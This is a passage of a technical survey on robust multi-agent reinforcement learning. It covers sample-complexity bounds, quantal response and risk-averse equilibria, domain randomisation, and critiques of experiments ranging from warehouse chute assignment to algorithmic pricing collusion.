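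Wang describes a result of this kind for TV sets by Li and colleagues (2025). Their bound contains the sum of the action counts, multiplied by a coefficient that measures how well the data cover departures by single agents. The coefficient is defined over joint actions, so the bound can still grow exponentially with the number of agents. If the ten robots chose actions at random while the company collected its data, each joint action would appear in only about one record in 1,024.

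Earlier work by Blanchet and colleagues (2023) also handles offline data. Shi and colleagues convert its sample bound to the generative-model setting and get $S^4(\prod_i A_i)^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$. Jiao and Li report smaller powers for the same work, $S^3$ and $(\prod_i A_i)^2$. By either account, the method needs far more samples than DR-NVI.

### Learning in the deployed system

Agents can also learn directly in the real environment, without a simulator. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* studies agents that play $K$ episodes there and treat it as the nominal environment. The uncertainty set then protects them against later changes in the environment rather than against simulator errors.

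We measure success by robust regret. For each episode, we find the most that any agent could have increased its robust value by changing only its own policy, then add these gaps over all $K$ episodes. If the total grows more slowly than $K$, the average gap shrinks towards zero.

The paper first proves that this can be impossible. In some games, every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to $K$, so the average gap never shrinks. This happens when the worst case includes states that the agents never reach in the real environment. For example, warehouse robots may never fall into a pit in the floor, but a TV ball includes environments in which they do, so their robust value depends on how well they could climb out. With a generative model, the designers could place a robot in the pit and test this, but robots that learn only from daily work get no data about it.

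Either of two assumptions removes this obstacle. With KL divergence, the worst case includes only next states that can already occur, which excludes the pit. With a TV uncertainty set, the agent only needs to know the worst state's value. Lu and colleagues (2024), whom Wang cites, showed for a single agent that robust learning becomes possible if the lowest value is zero. To compute the TV worst case, the agent needs $\min V$ and the outcomes it has seen, so if it knows that $\min V$ is zero, it never has to visit the worst state. A robot that earns nothing once it breaks down meets this condition. In a game, the condition would have to hold for every agent, so it fails if one agent still earns something in its own worst state.

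The paper's algorithm, MORNAVI, combines caution about the environment with optimism about actions that the agents have rarely tried. Before each episode, it estimates the kernel from all the data collected so far. It then calculates two robust values for each agent and joint action, one with a bonus added and one with the same bonus subtracted, to allow for error in the estimated kernel. The agents plan with the optimistic values, which leads them to try joint actions with little data, and the new data are then used to correct the estimates.

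Even when the worst case contains only reachable states, regret in some games must be at least about $\sqrt{K\prod_i A_i}$. For ten robots with two actions each, reducing the average gap to 0.1 would take about 100,000 episodes, ignoring constants. With ten actions each, it would take about a trillion. The algorithm's regret bounds also contain the product of the action counts. But Wang points out that the lower bound concerns robust Nash equilibria, which can take exponentially many samples to learn even without uncertainty. It does not rule out an online method for robust CCE that avoids the product.

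Ma and colleagues (2023) avoid it online, but under much stricter conditions. According to Jiao and Li, one of the 2023 results requires a radius of at most $\varepsilon/(SH^2)$. With 100 states, ten steps and ε = 1, the limit is 0.0001.

### Many states and tasks without an end

All these bounds grow with the number of states, which is enormous for a robot with a camera. Linear function approximation replaces the states with a short list of features, such as speed and distance to the next obstacle, and assumes that the quantities to be learned are weighted sums of them. The samples and computation needed then depend on the number of features. Wang lists two extensions of this kind for robust games, one by Zheng and Lin (2026) for agents that learn online and one by Gai and Shi (2026) for fictitious sets. Both still need good features, because if the weighted sums describe the environment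 badly, the approximation adds an error that more samples will not correct.

Backward planning also needs a last step to start from. The average-reward tasks that Roch and Wang study never end, so they have no last step, and any bound that grows with $H$ is useless for them. A positive TV radius makes part of the problem easier. The term $\sigma\min V$ is the same for every row, and the rest of the worst case shrinks differences between two sets of provisional values by a factor of $1-\sigma$. So if the other agents' policies stay fixed, one agent's values converge under repeated updates, up to a constant that doesn't affect its choices. In a general-sum game, though, the equilibrium of a state's table can jump from one update to the next, and the values of the whole game may never converge.

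### Very large populations

With thousands of similar agents, each has little influence and can respond to the population as a whole. In a stationary mean-field equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the share of the population in each state, and those shares stay constant when everyone follows the policy. The problem no longer depends on the number of agents. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* adds model uncertainty to these games, so that each agent prepares for the worst environment in its uncertainty set.

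A robust version has to specify whether the population moves according to the nominal environment or the worst-case one. With the nominal environment, agents plan for worst-case transitions but respond to a population that follows nominal ones. Using the worst-case environment for both is more consistent, but a small change in values can then make the population jump. Suppose two depots are the worst places to end up, worth 1.00 and 1.01. With a radius of 0.2, the worst-case row sends at least a fifth of the probability to the first depot. If that depot's value rises to 1.02, the row sends that fifth to the second depot instead. An agent's worst-case payoff changes by at most 0.02, but a fifth of the population may end up at a different depot at the next step. Proofs that an equilibrium exists usually require the population to respond continuously, so they must handle cases where the worst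 outcomes are tied.

The designers also want the result to work for their finite team. Suppose many robots choose between a corridor and a detour. Each route is worth 10, but the corridor jams and is worth 0 if more than 60% of the robots enter it. In an infinite population, every robot entering with probability 0.6 is an equilibrium, because exactly 60% enter and every robot gets 10. In a large but finite team, slightly more than 60% enter about half the time, so the corridor is worth about 5 on average and a robot gains about 5 by taking the detour instead. Adding more robots does not remove this gain. If the jam probability instead rose smoothly with the share of robots in the corridor, the gain would shrink as the team grew.

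Any such approximation therefore assumes smooth dependence on the population. It also assumes that the random events affecting each robot are mostly independent. If each of 1,000 robots independently has a 10% chance of breaking down on a given day, about 900 work every day. If instead a wet floor stops all of them on one day in ten, the average is still 900, but on any given day either all 1,000 work or none do. In a task without an end, the population must also return to its stationary shares after a random disturbance, because otherwise small deviations can add up over time.

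## Other remedies: softened choices, risk aversion and varied training environments

Robust equilibria are hard to compute when there are many agents, and in the fishing game robust planning only moved the threshold at which the fisher switches. The switch is abrupt because each player takes the better action with certainty, even when it is only slightly better. The remedies in this section change how agents choose between actions, or which environments they train in.

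### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced exact best responses with softer ones. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but not always, and each player's expectations about the others match what they really do. In the most common version, the logit, a player chooses action $a$ with probability

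$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{u(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{u(b)/T}},$$

where $u(a)$ is the action's expected payoff given the others' probabilities and $T$ is the temperature. If one of two actions is better by exactly $T$, the player chooses it 73% of the time. As $T$ approaches 0, the choices approach best responses. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones under such a rule.

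Take one round of the fishing game at a temperature of 0.1. The fisher's payoff is −1 for legal fishing and −20$p$ for illegal fishing, so the chance of illegal fishing is

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{(20p-1)/0.1}}.$$

This is 0.55 in city A and 0.45 in city B, whereas the exact equilibrium goes from 1 to 0. The officer patrols 99.7% of the time in city A and 95.5% in city B, because a patrol is worth about 1.6 in city A and 1.3 in city B, while staying in is worth 1. The officer's expected payoff falls from 1.59 to 1.29, a drop of 0.30 instead of 1.90.

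The smoothing depends on how the temperature compares with the payoffs. At $T = 0.01$, the chance of illegal fishing falls from 0.88 to 0.12, and at 0.001 the switch is almost complete again. The softened fisher also loses the licence in both cities if the game lasts long enough, after about 3,700 rounds in city A and 4,400 in city B. The outcomes are consistent, but city B now has considerable illegal fishing that its exact equilibrium did not have.

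### When the softened equilibrium is unique

The fisher's payoffs do not depend on the officer's choice, so this game has one softened equilibrium at every positive temperature. In games where each player's payoffs depend on the other's choice, softened choices can still reinforce one another.

Consider two players with two actions each. Let $D$ be the most that either player's payoff difference between its two actions can change when the other player switches. The logit curve is steepest at 50%, where a change of $x$ in the payoff difference moves the probability by about $x/(4T)$. Suppose a model error changes either player's payoff difference by at most $\Delta$. If $m$ is the larger of the two players' shifts in probability, then

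$$m \le \frac{\Delta + Dm}{4T}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \le \frac{\Delta}{4T-D} \quad\text{if } T > \frac{D}{4}.$$

With $\Delta = 0$, the bound implies that the game has only one equilibrium. Small errors shift this equilibrium at most in proportion to their size.

In the real corridor, the payoff from going is 6 higher than from waiting if the other robot waits and 1 lower if the other robot goes, so $D = 7$ and any temperature above 1.75 gives a unique equilibrium. At $T = 2$, each robot goes with probability 75% under the simulator's jam rate of 0.5 and 66% under the real rate of 0.7. Robots trained separately would all learn the same probabilities, so they would do as well with new partners as with the ones they trained with.

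A similar result holds for Q-learning in games of any finite size. Q-learning agents estimate the value of each action from experience, and here they choose by the logit rule. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) cites a proof that an idealised, continuous form of this process converges to a unique softened equilibrium if the temperature is high enough. According to *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021), in any game the points where the process can come to rest with every action still in use are exactly the quantal response equilibria. The required temperature depends on the game, and *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) relates it to a measure of how strongly the players influence one another, much like $D$ here.

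Below that temperature, the equilibrium can jump again. Consider the cooperation game, where defecting on a cooperator pays $1+ε$, at $T = 0.04$. When ε = −0.2, the game has a softened equilibrium where each player defects only 0.9% of the time. When ε = −0.1, the only softened equilibrium left is close to mutual defection, even though without softening, cooperation is an equilibrium up to ε = 0. Each player's small chance of defecting makes cooperation riskier for the other, who then defects more often, and so on. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, found such drastic changes at critical exploration rates in games with several Nash equilibria.

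Softening choices can also create new equilibria. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) shows that games with a single Nash equilibrium, including the prisoner's dilemma, can have several logit equilibria. For example, suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0.01 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. At $T = 0.1$, there is one equilibrium in which both players defect 84% of the time and two lopsided equilibria in which one player defects 99% of the time, for an average payoff of 1.35, and the other defects 55% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.03.

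### What softened agents give up

A logit response maximises expected payoff plus $T$ times the entropy of the player's choice. Entropy measures randomness and is at most $\ln m$ for $m$ actions, so a player gives up at most $T\ln m$ compared with its best response, or $HT\ln m$ over $H$ steps. *Beyond Strict Competition* (2023) likewise proves that every quantal response equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error that depends on the exploration rates. The fisher gives up only 0.009 a round at $T = 0.1$. In the corridor at $T = 2$, each robot earns about 10.9 but could earn 11.4 by always going.

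These losses are relative to the best response, and losses relative to a better equilibrium can be much larger. Two robots that reliably took turns going first would earn 13 each on average. In the cooperation game, a temperature of 0.3 guarantees a unique equilibrium, and raising ε from 0 to one millionth moves it by at most five millionths. But softening removes the jump by removing cooperation both before and after the change, since both players defect 96% of the time in that equilibrium and earn almost nothing.

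To recover the lost payoff, designers could start with a high temperature and lower it gradually. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that in almost all games the logit path then leads to one particular Nash equilibrium, but which one can depend on tiny differences in payoffs. Suppose going is worth 6.01 to robot A and 6 to robot B. A then goes more often than B at every temperature along the path, and the path ends with A going and B waiting. If the simulator gives the extra 0.01 to the wrong robot, the path ends with the roles reversed, and each robot's payoff changes by about 6.

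### Robustness as a penalty on the policy

Engineers often add an entropy bonus or a similar term to an agent's objective, a practice called regularisation, because it makes training more stable. McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, prove that robust planning amounts to regularisation of a particular kind. For uncertain rewards, they write an agent's worst-case payoff as

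$$\min_{u \in \mathcal U_i}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u_i^0] - \Omega_i(\pi),$$

where $u_i^0$ is the nominal reward and the penalty $\Omega_i(\pi)$ is the most that the errors could take from the agent under policy $\pi$. A policy is a robust Nash equilibrium exactly when it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game with these penalties. The result extends to Markov games by backward planning.

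The proof assumes that errors in different states and steps are independent, though errors within one state may depend on each other. It also restricts the size and shape of the uncertainty sets so that a robust equilibrium exists. When the transitions are uncertain, the penalty depends on the agent's future values as well as the policies.

The shape of the set determines the penalty. If every reward could be off by the same amount independently, the penalty is a constant and changes nothing. Suppose instead that the fisher's two rewards share an error budget, so that the squares of the two errors add up to at most $0.1^2$. The penalty is then

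$$0.1\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2},$$

which is 0.1 if the fisher always does the same thing and 0.07 if it chooses evenly. The best robust choice is to fish illegally 57% of the time in city A and 43% in city B. A worst case over a shared budget has smoothed the switch almost exactly as a temperature of 0.1 did, because relying on one action exposes the fisher to the whole error in that action's reward.

McMahan and colleagues show that entropy bonuses also correspond to robust games, with uncertainty sets that depend on the policy. The agent acts as if rewards could be overestimated by more for the actions it uses more. In city A at $T = 0.1$, the fisher acts as if the reward for illegal fishing could be overestimated by 0.02 more than the reward for legal fishing, which exactly cancels illegal fishing's advantage. (The paper gives the range for these errors with the opposite sign, which under its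 own definitions would favour predictable play.) Designers cannot measure such a set in advance because it changes with the policy. An entropy bonus therefore guarantees robustness to some errors, but possibly not to those in their simulator.

### Why robust zero-sum games are hard to solve

In ordinary two-player zero-sum games, linear programming finds a Nash equilibrium efficiently. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding a robust one is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player general-sum game. This holds even with a single state, a single step and independent errors in each reward.

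Their proof disguises a general-sum game as a robust zero-sum one. We can do this with the corridor. Start with these nominal rewards, which add up to zero in every cell:

| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −3, 3 |
| **A goes** | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

Now suppose each player's reward could be up to 3 lower than this if both wait and up to 4 lower if both go, with no uncertainty in the other two cells. The worst-case rewards are then −3 each if both wait, −4 each if both go, and still 3 and −3 otherwise. Adding 13 to every number gives the corridor's table of 10, 16 and 9. The robust equilibria of this zero-sum game are therefore exactly the corridor's three Nash equilibria.

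The same construction works for any two-player game if we subtract a large enough constant from the payoffs. An efficient method for all robust zero-sum games would therefore also solve all two-player general-sum games. McMahan and colleagues report that two-step zero-sum games are just as hard when only the transitions are uncertain.

The difficulty comes from penalties that depend on both players' choices together. Robot A's penalty here is 3 times the probability that both wait plus 4 times the probability that both go. If each player's penalty instead splits into a part $f_i$ that depends only on its own policy and a part that depends only on the opponent's, the second part cannot affect that player's choice. Player 1 then maximises, and player 2 minimises, the single quantity

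$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1,\pi_2}[r] - f_1(\pi_1) + f_2(\pi_2),$$

where $r$ is player 1's nominal reward. This is an ordinary zero-sum problem with penalties. McMahan and colleagues prove that it takes only polynomial time when the penalties are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, and easy to compute. The shared error budget belongs to this class, as do entropy bonuses.

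The polynomial-time result covers only two-player zero-sum games with uncertain rewards. A general-sum game usually remains general-sum after regularisation, and it can be just as hard to solve as before.

### Equilibria of risk-averse agents

Risk-averse agents accept a lower average payoff for a more predictable one. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues, 2022) applies this to the risk that other agents create. Each agent maximises its expected payoff minus $\gamma$ times the variance caused by the others' actions. Every agent must also give each action at least some small probability, so the others always allow for mistakes.

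In their example, two cars are stuck behind slow tractors. If both stay in lane, each gets a reward of 5. If only one overtakes, it gets 20 and the other gets 0. If both overtake, each gets −50. When the other car stays in lane 99% of the time, overtaking yields about 19 on average with a variance of about 48, while staying yields about 5 with a variance of about 0.3. An agent with $\gamma$ above roughly 0.3 therefore stays in lane.

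Slumbers and colleagues prove that every finite game has a risk-averse equilibrium. Players can look for one by repeatedly responding to the others' average past behaviour. If the strategies settle, they form a risk-averse equilibrium, but in some games they may not settle. The right $\gamma$ is also hard to choose before training.

Penalizing variance also penalizes outcomes that are better than expected. Suppose one action always pays 10 and another pays 10 or 30 with equal probability, depending on the opponent. The second is never worse, but its mean is 20 and its variance is 100, so at $\gamma = 0.2$ it scores $20 - 0.2 \times 100 = 0$ and the agent prefers the first, which scores 10. In the fishing game, penalizing variance caused by the opponent would not prevent the switch, because the officer's actions cause no variance in the fisher's reward. If the fisher were averse to the randomness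 of punishment itself, the threshold would move, as it did in the robust equilibrium, but the switch would still be abrupt.

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, use risk measures that never rank an action above another if its outcomes are all at least as bad as the other's. Using such a measure is equivalent to assuming that an adversary shifts the opponents' strategies to harm the player, subject to a penalty for the shift. A larger risk-aversion parameter $\tau_i$ lowers this penalty. They note that risk aversion alone does not make equilibria easy to compute, so they add softened choices, with a weight $T_i$. They call the result a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium.

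The proof for two agents adds their two adversaries to the game as players. Ordinary learning algorithms lead to a CCE of this four-player game. If the agents' choices are soft enough relative to their risk aversion, each agent's average strategy in that CCE forms an equilibrium of the original risk-averse game. When the adversary's cost is the KL divergence divided by $\tau_i$, and the softening term is the log barrier, which adds up $-\ln\pi_i(a)$ over the agent's actions, the condition works out as

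$$\tau_1\tau_2\,T_1T_2 \ge 1.$$

Unlike the temperature that guarantees a unique quantal response equilibrium, this condition does not depend on the payoffs, so designers can meet it without knowing the game. More risk-averse agents need less softening. For example, if $T_i = 0.1$ for both agents, $\tau_i = 10$ is enough.

The drawback is that the agents may take little account of how the others are likely to behave. In the corridor with these settings, one equilibrium has each robot going only about 10% of the time and earning about 10.5. Either could earn 15.3 by always going, but it plans as if the other robot were almost certain to go. As $\tau_i$ grows, the agents' policies approach those that guarantee the highest payoff against any opponent. That guaranteed payoff cannot change abruptly when the game changes slightly, but in the cooperation game it is 0.

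In the Markov version, agents can also be averse to uncertain transitions. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that if the rewards and transitions are known, the computation stays tractable under any well-defined measure of this risk, because the condition for tractability restricts only agents' aversion to risk from one another. Designers could therefore combine a worst case over transitions with softened, risk-averse play. If they have to estimate the transitions, the method needs samples of every joint action, so the curse of multiagency remains.

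*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also separates the two risks, and notes that the risk from opponents changes as they learn while the risk from the environment stays the same. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) extends the approach to two-player discounted games. Its learning rule converges if the discount factor is not too high. The proof relies on strong monotonicity, which also means that each state's payoff table has at most one equilibrium. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) seeks similar guarantees for actor-critic methods, which train a policy and an estimate of its value together.

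### Training in many environments

Engineers can also vary the simulator during training by drawing the friction, delays or jam probability at random from a chosen range at the start of each episode. This method, usually called domain randomisation, optimises the average return over the range, while a robust equilibrium optimises the return in the worst environment.

Maximizing the average return and planning for the worst case can lead to different choices. Suppose the robot that earns 1 per step for up to 1,000 steps has a breakdown chance of either 0 or 0.004 per step, with equal probability. Its expected return is 1,000 if the chance is 0 and 245 if it is 0.004, so the average is about 623. A robot trained on the average would work rather than take an immediate reward of 500, while one that planned for the worst case would take the 500. An environment that makes up 1% of the training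 episodes also has only 1% of the weight in the average, however badly the agents do in it.

When agents cannot tell which environment they are in, training them over a range of environments produces an equilibrium of the game with averaged returns, which can also have thresholds. If $p$ varies evenly between 0.044 and 0.054, its average is 0.049, and illegal fishing is worth −0.98 on average, as in city A. A fisher trained this way fishes illegally, while one trained on a range centred on city B's value of 0.051 would never do so.

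Agents that can identify the environment, from a sensor or from their recent experience, may learn a different policy for each one. A fisher that can read $p$ from a display will fish illegally in city A and legally in city B, and the officer will respond accordingly. Training then produces two separate equilibria within one set of policies, so behavior still jumps between the cities.

Identifying the environment cannot hurt a single agent, which can always ignore the information, but it can leave every player in a game worse off. Suppose ε in the cooperation game is −0.2 or 0.1 with equal probability. If neither player can tell which, the average ε is −0.05, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and gives each player 1 in both environments. If both can tell, they defect when ε is 0.1, and their average payoff is at most 0.5.

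Agents may also disagree about which environment they are in. Suppose two robots meet in a passage and each receives a reward of 10 if both keep to the better side, 5 if both keep to the other side, and 0 if they collide. The better side is the left in half the environments and the right in the rest. If both robots always keep left, they average 7.5. If each independently identifies the environment correctly 80% of the time and keeps to the side it thinks is better, they collide 32% of the time and average only 6.6. Choosing sides this way gives a higher average than always keeping left only if each robot is right more than 86% of the time.

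Even a policy that identifies its environment perfectly can fail if that environment has several equilibria, because the other players may have learned a different one. If each of ten training environments has two equally likely equilibria, the probability that two separate training runs reach the same equilibrium in all ten is 1 in 1,024.

### Adapting again after deployment

All these remedies fix something before deployment: the temperature, the degree of caution or the range of environments. Agents that keep learning afterwards respond to the environment they are actually in. In the fishing game, this brings back the sharp difference between the cities:

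| Method used in each city | Illegal fishing in A and B | Officer's payoff in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Full adaptation to the true $p$ | 100%, 0% | 2.90, 1.00 |
| Training over $p$ within 0.005 of the city's value | 100%, 0% | 2.90, 1.00 |
| Softened choices, $T = 0.1$ | 55%, 45% | 1.59, 1.29 |
| Robust equilibrium, radius 0.005 | 0%, 0% | 1.00, 1.00 |

No row is best for everyone. The robust equilibrium treats the cities alike but gives the officer the least, while full adaptation gives the officer the most in one city and the least in the other.

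Softened choices also limit the damage from one-sided adaptation. When an exact fisher alone adapted to city B, the officer's payoff fell from 2.90 to 0. With both players softened, it falls from 1.59 to 1.30, because the fisher's behaviour changes little.

Adaptation needs data from the real system, which can be slow or dangerous to collect. A policy trained over varied environments may be a safer starting point than one trained in a single simulator, but the agents still have to agree on an equilibrium while they are all changing. This is less of a problem for softened agents with a unique equilibrium, provided that their learning converges and their temperature stays the same. Engineers often reduce random exploration during training because exploration lowers performance. If they lower the temperature after deployment, the fisher's choices sharpen again, and at a temperature of 0.001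 the two cities are back at opposite equilibria.

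## Experiments with trained agents in changed environments

The corridor and the fishing game are small enough to solve by hand. In larger games, researchers have to train the agents and measure how they perform when something changes. Many of these experiments change more than one thing at a time, so it is often hard to tell what caused a drop in performance.

### Noisy rewards in four small games

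Zhang and colleagues ran an early test of robust training in 2020, using four simple simulated games in which agents move in two dimensions. They added random noise to the rewards, keeping the average at the true value, and varied the size of the noise, λ.

Their method extends MADDPG, which trains a policy network for each agent and a second network that estimates the value of the agents' joint actions. The robust version also trains a network for each agent's imaginary opponent, "nature", which adjusts the rewards to lower that agent's return.

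In the game of keep-away, an agent and an adversary compete to occupy a target. Against an adversary trained with ordinary MADDPG, the agent spent this many steps per episode on the target:

| Noise λ | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.6 |
| 1 | 6.2 ± 2.8 | 10.2 ± 3.1 |
| 2 | 3.8 ± 2.3 | 7.2 ± 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.4 ± 1.4 | 5.4 ± 2.6 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over 25 pairings, one for each combination of five trained agents and five trained adversaries. Because the pairings reuse the same agents and adversaries, they provide less independent evidence than 25 separate training runs would.

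The robust agent does better at every level of reward noise above zero. The differences between the rows must come from noise during training. A trained policy chooses actions from what the agent observes, not from its reward, so reward noise added after training could not change how long the agent stays on the target. The experiment therefore shows that robust training can cope better with a noisy learning signal, but not that policies trained in a clean simulator still work in a changed environment. If the noise averages to zero, it also does not change the game's equilibria.

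The other games gave mixed results. In cooperative navigation, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. Over five runs, every method succeeded in almost all episodes without noise, but only the robust agents still had a high success rate at high noise. In physical deception, two agents try to reach a target while hiding it from an adversary. As λ rose from 0 to 3, the ordinary agents' success rate fell from 87% to 61%. The robust agents' rate fell from 83% to 77%, rose to 86%, then fell to 72%. More noise should not help, so the nine-point rise suggests that chance differences between runs are about as large as some of the differences between the methods.

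Zhang and colleagues did not run a single-agent control in any of the four games, so the results don't show whether noise harms groups more than it harms single learners.

### Assigning chutes in a sorting warehouse

*Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping* (Liu, Iloglu and colleagues, 2025) tests robust training in simulations of an Amazon sorting warehouse. Robots carry packages to chutes, and each chute serves one destination at a time. If a package's destination has too few chutes, the package goes around again. Each destination is an agent that requests chutes. The environment changes when the mix of destinations among arriving packages changes.

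Their method groups past arrivals into patterns. For each state $s$ and joint action $a$, it trains the agents on the pattern $g$ with the lowest expected reward:

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \min_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P_g}\big[r(s,a;X)\big] + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a'),$$

where $X$ stands for the arrivals and $\tilde Q$ is the worst-case value of an action. Because the minimum applies at every step, the agents prepare for days on which the pattern keeps switching, even if no real day does. Checking every pattern at every step is slow, and took about 924 hours of training in the larger simulation. Liu and colleagues therefore train a separate network beforehand to predict the worst pattern.

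The smaller simulation has 20 destinations, ten chutes and nine arrival patterns. All the methods in the table used the same nine patterns in training, and the policies stayed fixed during testing:

| Training method | Packages sent round again |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.16% ± 2.35% |
| Pattern drawn at random at each step | 1.56% ± 1.45% |
| Predicted worst pattern | 0.56% ± 0.18% |
| Separate policy for each pattern | 0.53% ± 0.14% |

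The robust policy came within 0.03 percentage points of policies trained separately for each pattern. The second method, a form of domain randomisation, closed only about a third of the gap between ordinary training and those separate policies.

However, a single policy can do well in all nine of these patterns. By the paper's formula for arrivals, more than 99.8% of packages in every pattern go to the first ten destinations. With ten chutes, permanently assigning one to each of these destinations would leave at most about 0.14% of packages without a chute, fewer than any of the trained policies did. In the fishing game, by contrast, the fisher's best action in one city is wrong in the other.

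The larger simulation has 120 destinations, 187 chutes and 21 patterns from four years of data. The ordinary policy trained only on Year 4, while the robust policy trained on all 21 patterns. Liu and colleagues report only improvements over the ordinary policy, for confidentiality. On average, the robust policy reduced the recirculation rate, the share of packages sent round again, by 80% and raised throughput by 5.6%. Separate policies for each pattern reduced the rate by 85% and raised throughput by 9.8%.

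The robust policy achieved little more than half of the available gain in throughput, although Liu and colleagues call its shortfall marginal. Going by the averages, it also sent over a third more packages round again than the separate policies did.

The paper's detailed results also don't match its summary. Averaged over the 21 patterns, they give a throughput gain of 10.2% instead of 5.6%, and an 82% fall in the number of recirculated packages where the summary gives 34%. Recirculation fell in every pattern, so the direction of the result is clear even if its size is not. By year, the detailed results average:

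| Test data | Reduction in recirculation rate | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 94% | +27% |
| Year 2 | 87% | +5% |
| Year 3 | 84% | +7% |
| Year 4 | 62% | +3% |

The robust policy's advantage is smallest in the year the ordinary policy was trained on, as we would expect if unfamiliar arrivals make the ordinary policy perform worse. But the robust policy was also trained on more varied data. Training an ordinary policy on all 21 patterns would have shown how much of the gain came from variety alone.

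This experiment is weak evidence about strategic effects, even though it has 120 agents. The agents share one network, and a solver chooses the allocation of chutes with the highest estimated total value. In effect, a single planner runs the warehouse, and no destination puts its own interest ahead of the others'. The ordinary policy's losses are therefore the kind a single agent would suffer if demand changed.

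### Games with shifted transitions

*Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* tests changes in transitions instead. Each agent in a large population occupies a place on a ring and can stay or try to move one place clockwise, but sometimes slips. It gets a reward for reaching a goal and pays a penalty that grows with the share of the population at the same place. The paper computes an ordinary and a robust equilibrium from the known model, without learning from samples, and compares their values in the worst environment within a given radius of that model.

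As the radius of the uncertainty set grows, the ordinary equilibrium loses much more of its value than the robust one. This holds for both kinds of set tested, one based on KL divergence and the other on the $L_1$ distance, which is twice the TV distance. However, the test compares worst-case values, which the robust policy is designed to maximise, so we can't infer from it which policy would earn more in a particular changed environment, such as one where agents slip twice as often.

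A second test uses the population's robust policy in finite groups of $N$ agents. The most that an agent could gain by departing from the policy falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so making the group four times as large roughly halves the possible gain. But the same paper constructs a robust game in which the possible gain never falls below a fixed amount, however many agents there are.

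In *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026) study agents that learn by playing in the nominal environment. In a general-sum game, their robust algorithm performed substantially better under shifted transitions than a non-robust version, and it was competitive with an exact robust method.

Both papers justify robust training partly by arguing that interactions between agents amplify model errors. Comparing robust with ordinary multi-agent learners can't test this argument, because a robust policy can outperform an ordinary one even with a single agent.

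### How much robust training costs when nothing changes

Zhang and colleagues' games without noise give the most direct measurements. In the last row, both kinds of predator chase a prey trained by ordinary MADDPG:

| Game without noise | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-away: agent's steps on target | 16.8 | 5.1 |
| Physical deception: agents' success | 87% | 83% |
| Cooperative navigation: success | almost 100% | almost 100% |
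| Predator-prey: touches by the predators | 2.3 | 3.4 |

Robust training reduced the agent's time on the target by about 70% in the worst case, but robust predators did better than ordinarily trained ones. The predators' result surprised Zhang and colleagues. They suggest that nature's network may have learned the true rewards closely in that game, which would make robust training similar to ordinary training. That could explain equal performance, but not why the robust predators did better.

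In keep-away, an agent trained robustly with λ = 1 spent twice as long on the target as one trained without noise. The robust agent's poor result at zero noise may therefore be due to a problem with the training rather than to the agent's caution.

The warehouse tests also included Year 4, the year the ordinary policy was trained on, so little changed in that case. Compared with the ordinary policy, the robust policy reduced throughput in two of that year's five patterns, by 1.0% and 5.9%, and raised it in the other three. It lowered the recirculation rate in all five.

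If training had found the best possible policy for Year 4, no other policy could have earned the team a higher average reward on the same mix of arrivals. So when a robust policy does better in an unchanged environment, ordinary training probably did not find the best policy. The extra variety or harder cases may have helped the robust agents learn. These experiments therefore compare two imperfect training procedures, and the difference in reward does not isolate how much reward agents lose by being cautious.

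### Pricing algorithms that meet an unfamiliar rival

Some of the clearest evidence about partners comes from economics. Two sellers repeatedly set prices, and each uses Q-learning to find the most profitable price given both sellers' prices in the previous round. When the two algorithms train together, they usually settle on prices well above the single-round Nash equilibrium, an outcome economists call algorithmic collusion. Customers pay the higher prices, so only the sellers lose if the collusion fails.

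Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, asked whether collusion learned in training carries over to a real market. Their algorithms needed over two million rounds of training on average, so a firm would probably train its algorithm offline and then use it against a rival the algorithm had never met. They ran 250 training sessions at each of eight cost levels and measured collusion with an index that is 0 at the profits of the one-round Nash equilibrium and 1 at the highest joint profits. At the end of training, the average index was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the cost level, with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 across sessions.

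They then froze the policies and paired sellers from different sessions. In some pairings, the new rival also had different costs from the old one:

| | Same costs as in training | Rival's costs changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Same rival** | 0.70 to 0.87 | Not tested |
| **New rival** | About 0 | About 0.22 |

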